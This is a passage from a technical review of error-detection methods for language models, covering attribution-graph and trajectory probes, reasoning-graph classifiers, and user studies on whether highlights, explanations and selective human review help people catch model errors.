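Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean logic, beat the best untrained score. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the energy score's 0.626, although GSM8K also consists largely of arithmetic. In two transfers, the classifier ranked errors as less suspect than correct steps. Training on all three tasks restored performance on arithmetic and GSM8K but recovered only part of the loss on Boolean logic.

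Graph statistics, like hidden states, become much less useful for detecting errors when the task changes. People can interpret density and path length, but the values that indicate an error still depend on the task.

The follow-up on code found the same pattern. He and colleagues built a graph for each line of code written by Gemma-2-2B, with labels from GPT-4o. Classifiers trained and tested on the same programming language reached an AUROC of 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++. The best baselines scored between 0.51 and 0.59, but none of the baselines was a trained probe. When the training and test languages differed, the classifiers' AUROC fell to 0.53–0.62. He and colleagues describe the patterns as universal because these scores still beat the top token probability, but they did so by only 0.02 to 0.06. On C++, the classifier trained on Python scored lower than the best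 training-free method.

### Changing the computation

With an attribution graph, researchers can alter a suspicious component and see whether the error disappears, which a probe score alone does not allow. When CRV flagged the step 7 × 14 = 98, unusually high activation in a late layer contributed to the score. Zhao and colleagues traced this activation to a multiplication feature in the last layer. They restarted the solution just before the error and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, followed by 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

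In a second case, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42 because it subtracted 41 from −1. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, giving −41.

Both experiments show that the chosen features influence which operation the model performs, but they are weaker evidence that CRV found the cause of the errors. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the output, so switching off a multiplication feature there is close to lowering the probability of the word "Multiply". That could change the solution regardless of what caused the mistake. The researchers also had to interpret the features themselves, because the classifier receives only summary statistics and cannot distinguish a multiplication feature from any other. They call the work a proof of concept and report neither a success rate over a larger set of errors nor a comparison with randomly chosen features.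 In one similar case, He and colleagues fixed a faulty line in a binary search by suppressing a feature.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a broader intervention. They built attribution graphs for Llama-3-8B as it answered questions using retrieved passages. Correct answers had longer chains of influence and more connections, while wrong answers depended more on a few central nodes and showed less processing of the question in the early layers. Guo and colleagues therefore increased attention among the question's tokens, reduced early attention to the passages, and strengthened the question's link to the answer in the upper layers. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. The diagnosis came from the same 667 questions, so a new set would be a better test.

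They also trained a neural network to classify the graphs as correct or incorrect. Averaged over three datasets, its accuracy was 11.5% higher than that of the model's own yes-or-no judgement, the only baseline. The structural difference may not extend to every kind of error. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found only slight differences between the graphs of correct and hallucinated answers in a model that answers questions about images.

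### The path through the layers

A much cheaper way to describe a computation is to follow how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, record the vector $m_\ell$ that the MLP in each layer $\ell$ adds to the hidden state. The running total $s_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} m_k$ traces a path through the model, and eleven formulas describe its shape at each layer. Cumulative coherence, for example, compares the distance from the start with the length of the path:

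$$C_\ell = \frac{\lVert s_\ell \rVert}{\sum_{k \le \ell} \lVert m_k \rVert}.$$

Two updates of equal length give a coherence of 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they cancel out. Other formulas measure sharp turns in the path, or whether a layer pushes against the direction in which the path ends.

Two of the eleven formulas always give the same number, which leaves ten distinct values per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the linear probe takes 320 values as input, plus the same 320 multiplied by MSP. A penalty sets many of the probe's weights to zero. The probe used 8,000 labelled answers per dataset for training and tuning, far more than the few hundred that ordinary probes often need.

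Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice datasets. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all cut-offs. The probe had a lower error rate than MSP in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. It improved on MSP most where MSP did worst, lowering the error rate by up to 21.8 percentage points. Without MSP as an input, the probe still beat it in 35 combinations.

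The trajectory probe compares less favourably with the paper's reference detector, a neural network trained on the hidden states of every layer. Eusebi and colleagues write that their probe matched or outperformed this network in 24 combinations, but their full table shows the probe ahead in only nine and level in one, so the count must include near-ties. The network did better in all 18 comparisons on the dialogue and summary datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. For Qwen2.5-7B on summaries, the network's average error rate was 10.6%, compared with 20.7% for the probe and 30.3% for MSP.

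The probe's weights also differ between tasks. For Qwen2.5-14B, errors on summaries went with large updates in the last quarter of the layers, while errors on reading comprehension went with a sideways drift near the middle. Even one feature can be hard to interpret. In one pair of exam answers, both with an MSP of 0.97, the wrong answer's path was already close to its final direction in the early layers, but on summaries, reaching the final direction by the middle layers counted as a sign of a correct answer.

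Like CRV, the geometric probe did not transfer reliably. When Eusebi and colleagues tested it on a dataset left out of training, it beat MSP in only some cases. Srey and colleagues had more success with internal variance, which also compares the layers' directions.

### Graphs of the written reasoning

Another approach builds the graph from the text of the solution, without access to the model's activations. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) splits long solutions into steps, which become the nodes. Llama-3.1-8B labels the link between each pair of steps, for example as an inference, an observation or a repetition. A small neural network then uses only the graph, not the text, to predict whether the final answer is correct. *LCoT-GV* (2026) builds similar graphs but uses entailment models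 to find the links.

The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model that wrote the solution | Length only | Tree of steps | Graph of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph beats length alone by 3 to 8 points, a modest gain for a method that requires so much labelling. On the first model's solutions, a logistic regression on hand-made graph statistics, such as density and the number of edges, reached only 60.5%, which is worse than length. This is another reason to compare CRV with a length baseline, since its statistics are similar. The trained network did better partly because it used link types. Hiding which links were inferences lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 63.0%.

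Structure was almost no help in detecting errors within a step. A version of the network that was trained to label individual steps identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of hallucinated ones. Banfi and colleagues explain that redundancy depends on how a step relates to the others, while a wrong calculation can occupy the same place in the graph as a right one.

The graph does add information that entropy lacks. Banfi and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of 600 exam questions five times, then used a score to choose one answer. Choosing at random would have been 43.2% accurate. Using the graph network's score raised accuracy to 54.5%, and combining it with average token entropy raised accuracy to 56.1%. The two scores were only weakly correlated, so they must partly detect different failures. Labelling the links took 2.28 minutes per solution on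 an RTX 3090 graphics card, while the entropy comes from probabilities that the model computes anyway.

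## Whether a readable detector helps the people overseeing a model

Researchers often recommend theory-inspired detectors on the grounds that people can understand them. Bhatt, for example, described PCIB as interpretable but did not test it on users. A readable detector could help developers notice that it relies on a shortcut, such as answer length. It could also help reviewers check flagged outputs faster or more accurately, and help engineers learn what caused an error and repair it. Each benefit needs its own evidence, since a detector can point a reviewer to an incorrect word without showing why the model chose it.

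### Finding a detector's shortcuts

A formula at least shows what goes into a score. Anyone who reads PCIB's formula for context adherence can see that it penalises short contexts. A reader can't tell from a linear probe's 4,096 weights whether the probe has learned to recognise errors or just long answers.

Weights on named features are easier to read, which Bachar and colleagues give as a reason for using ridge regression in their content-moderation system. But several of their features, such as the highest label probability and the gap between the top two probabilities, measure nearly the same thing. Ridge regression spreads weight across correlated features, so a small weight doesn't mean a feature is uninformative. Bachar and colleagues did not test whether reading the weights helped anyone find a fault.

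Control experiments can expose shortcuts even in a detector people can't read. *PARALLAX* used a classifier that compared only the wording of answers, and De Negri and colleagues used a rule based only on length. A readable formula can still help people choose which control to run. For example, the lookback ratio's formula suggests a control for answer length.

### Two ways to highlight code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlights help programmers correct code written by a language model. Thirty employees of a technology company each worked on three faulty programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model, for up to ten minutes per program. Each person saw one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended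 to edit. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters over the three programs.

An improbable token is often harmless. When a program needs a new variable, "total", "count" and "result" may all be good names. If the model gives each a probability of 0.3, whichever it picks falls below the study's cut-off of 0.694 and is highlighted. The same happens when there are several correct ways to write a function.

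A real error can be highly probable in its context. One of the programs used "end", which is not a keyword in Python, and the probability highlights missed it. Codex had written that program in the style of Ruby, which does use "end", so the preceding code probably made the word easy to predict.

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
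| Time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | 0.002 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.145 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | 0.009 |
| Mental workload, 0 to 100 | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.228 |
| Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 | < 0.001 |

Programmers took 10% less time with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted (p = 0.003). They also took 7% less time than with no highlights, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably reduced the measured gain, since 44% of programmers ran out of time with likely edits highlighted, compared with 70% in each of the other conditions. Highlighting improbable tokens had no clear benefit over no highlights on any measure.

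The likely-edit highlights also changed where people made edits. Programmers changed or deleted 64.7% of the tokens marked as likely edits, compared with 46.5% of the same tokens without highlights. For improbable tokens, highlighting raised the share only from 23.2% to 26.1%.

The edit predictions came from nine other programmers who had worked on the same programs. Six of them corrected each program, and a token got a highlight if at least four of the six had edited it. The experiment therefore shows what a very good predictor could achieve. A detector trained on other code would make more mistakes, so its highlights would probably help less.

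Even these highlights may have encouraged some overreliance. In one task, they pointed to a fix that passed the unit tests but mishandled a rare case. Only two or three programmers in each condition submitted this incomplete fix. Those who saw likely edits highlighted did so after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 with no highlights and 9.05 with improbable tokens highlighted, but with so few people the difference could be chance.

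### Highlights for translators and patients' questions

Accurate highlights do not always save time. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, measured by running the model ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off. A third saw highlights from a detector trained on human error annotations, and a fourth saw highlights on the words that at least two of three other translators had changed.

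This last condition resembles the likely-edit highlights for code, but none of the three conditions made translators consistently faster. The trained detector had no significant advantage over the uncertainty signal at predicting edits. Translators into Italian edited 28% of the text highlighted by the detector and 25% of the text highlighted for uncertainty. For Dutch, the figures were 24% and 20%.

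These percentages partly reflect the highlights' influence on the translators. Those working into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while those working into Dutch edited about a third less. The clearest benefit was on 13 serious errors that the researchers planted, such as changed numbers and negated statements. Translators with highlights edited 16% to 20% more of these errors, although most said the highlights had not helped them find anything they would otherwise have missed. Each condition had only three translators per language, so differences between translators could hide a moderate effect on speed.

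Highlights can also make people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions each, with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the model's stated confidence in the whole answer, its stated confidence in each reasoning step, or red shading on words with low token probabilities. Everyone could follow source links or search the web.

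| Display | Agreed with the model | Final answers correct | Clicked a source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| Confidence in each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Shading on improbable words | 73.0% | 64.8% | No significant change |

Word shading raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People may have taken unshaded words as confirmed, but the study did not test this. Showing confidence in each step reduced checking instead, and people searched the web on 24.7% of questions, down from 34.2%. Showing confidence in the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or accuracy.

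The study can't show whether the level of detail caused these effects, because the word shading used token probabilities and the other displays used the model's own statements. Villavicencio and colleagues also kept scores that were confidently wrong, as real scores often are. A more accurate detector with the same display might have improved people's answers.

### When explanations increase misplaced trust

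A detector could give an explanation with each flag instead of a number. To compare explanations with simpler kinds of help, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-extracted facts each, such as the location of a study. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full source article, another had the three most relevant passages, and the third had an explanation by a language model.

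The paper's averages also make it possible to work out how many wrong answers people accepted. If they accepted a share $w$ of the wrong answers, then with 70% of answers correct,

$$w = 0.5 + \frac{\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy}}{0.6}.$$

| Help provided | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
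| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but people given explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people given the article. This is hard to see in overall accuracy because the people given explanations also accepted nearly all the correct answers. The passages saved time without causing the same problem.

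The study's instructions probably made the explanations more misleading. Participants read that another AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but that AI had instructions to justify the answer. A model asked for an honest assessment might have caused less misplaced trust. Still, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

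Showing people arguments for and against an answer may be safer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to university-entrance problems in science and mathematics that few of them could solve. Half the answers were wrong, and each of the five conditions had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
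|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, the difference between any two conditions has a standard error of around 7 percentage points, so the apparent harm from one-sided arguments and the apparent benefit of two-sided ones could both be noise. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 20.8 points with two-sided arguments and 21.0 with the model's full reasoning. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

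Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how informative an explanation was. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have described how the first model reached its answer. To find out whether a readable detector helps, developers should measure how many errors users catch as well as asking whether users like it.

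### Choosing what a person should review

A detector can help reviewers without explaining anything, by selecting outputs for them to check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with an AI system that searches the web and judges whether a sentence is accurate. The system produced up to 50 verdicts on each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one. Like semantic entropy, this signal is based on agreement and requires no training.

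The system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so this gain may be slightly overstated.

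They also tried nine ways of helping the raters. Only search results with quoted evidence clearly improved the average rater's accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the system's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the raters had evidence, the combined system's accuracy rose to 91.3%.

Some of that rise may come from practice, because the round with evidence came later and earlier participants could take part again. In a third round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no assistance. By then, evidence gave no clear benefit, and showing raters the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

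Bachar and colleagues used a trained detector to choose which moderation verdicts a person should review. When GPT-4o-mini moderated text, they put the total cost of errors and reviews at $38 with the detector, $132 with the best single score (the gap between the top two label probabilities), and $127 when accepting every verdict. On short videos, the detector reduced the reported cost for GPT-4o-mini from $37 with the best single score to $22, but did not reduce it for Qwen3-14B.

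These savings depend on the formula that counts the benefit of each caught error twice, and they disappear when each error counts once. In the text test, 135 verdicts were wrong, so a missed error cost about $0.94 and a review about $0.60. The reported $38 implies that 148 reviews caught about 95 of the errors. The 40 missed errors and 148 reviews would then cost

$$40 \times 0.94 + 148 \times 0.60 \approx \$127,$$

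the same as reviewing nothing. By this calculation, the detector saved no money for any of the seven models tested on text. A stricter cut-off might save some, because the researchers chose theirs to minimise the incorrect formula.

The detector was still much better than the single scores at choosing what to review. For GPT-4o-mini, catching about 103 errors with the best single score took 331 reviews, which would cost about $229, counting each error once.

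Two of the detector's inputs, the indicators of missing evidence and of an unclear policy, also offer a reason for the uncertainty. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with an unclear policy to improve the policy. They tested these indicators only as inputs to the classifier. Removing them raised the reported cost, most visibly for two small Gemini models. No reviewers took part, so the test doesn't show whether the indicators help people make better decisions or whether the stated reasons are accurate.

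### Detecting an error and repairing it

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a model's errors can be corrected by shifting its hidden state along a direction that distinguishes errors from correct answers. They used seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on each model's answers to 500 trivia questions, then shifted the hidden state at one layer just before the answer began, using three strengths in each direction. None of these shifts turned a wrong answer into a right one in any of the models.

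The probes detected errors with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73, but a simple confidence score based on token probabilities did better in five models. Its largest lead was 0.10 in the paper's table but 0.157 in the abstract. Unlike the confidence score, the probes could give a warning before the model had written anything.

Correcting an answer takes more information than detecting an error. A direction shared by many questions might indicate that "Jane Austen" is probably wrong, but it cannot contain the name "George Eliot" and the right answers to all the other questions. Shifting the model along that direction could help only if it already had the right answer as a close alternative. The experiment tested only one layer and one position, and a broader intervention might work better. None of the more than 2,000 wrong answers was corrected, so the shifts may have barely changed the text.

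A model's errors can be hard to repair even when there are only two possible answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B decide whether 400 patient cases contained a hazard that needed urgent attention. It missed 79 of 144 hazards, although a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The most successful intervention pushed the hidden state towards that of correctly detected hazards. The model then caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but no longer caught 4 of the 65 it had detected before. The researchers computed the direction of this push from the same cases, so results on new ones could be worse.

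The probe's high score may depend on a shortcut. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patient encounters. A probe that detected only the source of a case would have an AUROC of 0.83. The model may therefore encode less information about the hazards than the probe's score suggests.

Readable internal concepts did not make errors easier to repair. Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Of five settings for the hazard-related concepts, switching them off worked best, which is the opposite of what their names suggest. This corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught, and switching off random concepts worked about as well.

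Adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into more interpretable parts, changed none of Qwen's decisions. However, the researchers had trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about better-trained features. Zhao and colleagues had more success with their multiplication feature, but only in isolated examples.

Engineers can often repair errors without understanding their cause. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods. A detector can trigger this kind of repair. For example, Prasad and colleagues used probes to choose which claims a model should correct.

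Even a signal with a clear formula may not explain a particular error. In the *Middlemarch* example, a token entropy of 0.94 shows that the model divided its probability among several names. The entropy could be the same whether the model never learned who wrote the book or learned it but was misled by a phrase in the question. Giving the model a reliable source might fix the first problem, and rewording the question might fix the second. An engineer needs evidence beyond the entropy to choose between these fixes.
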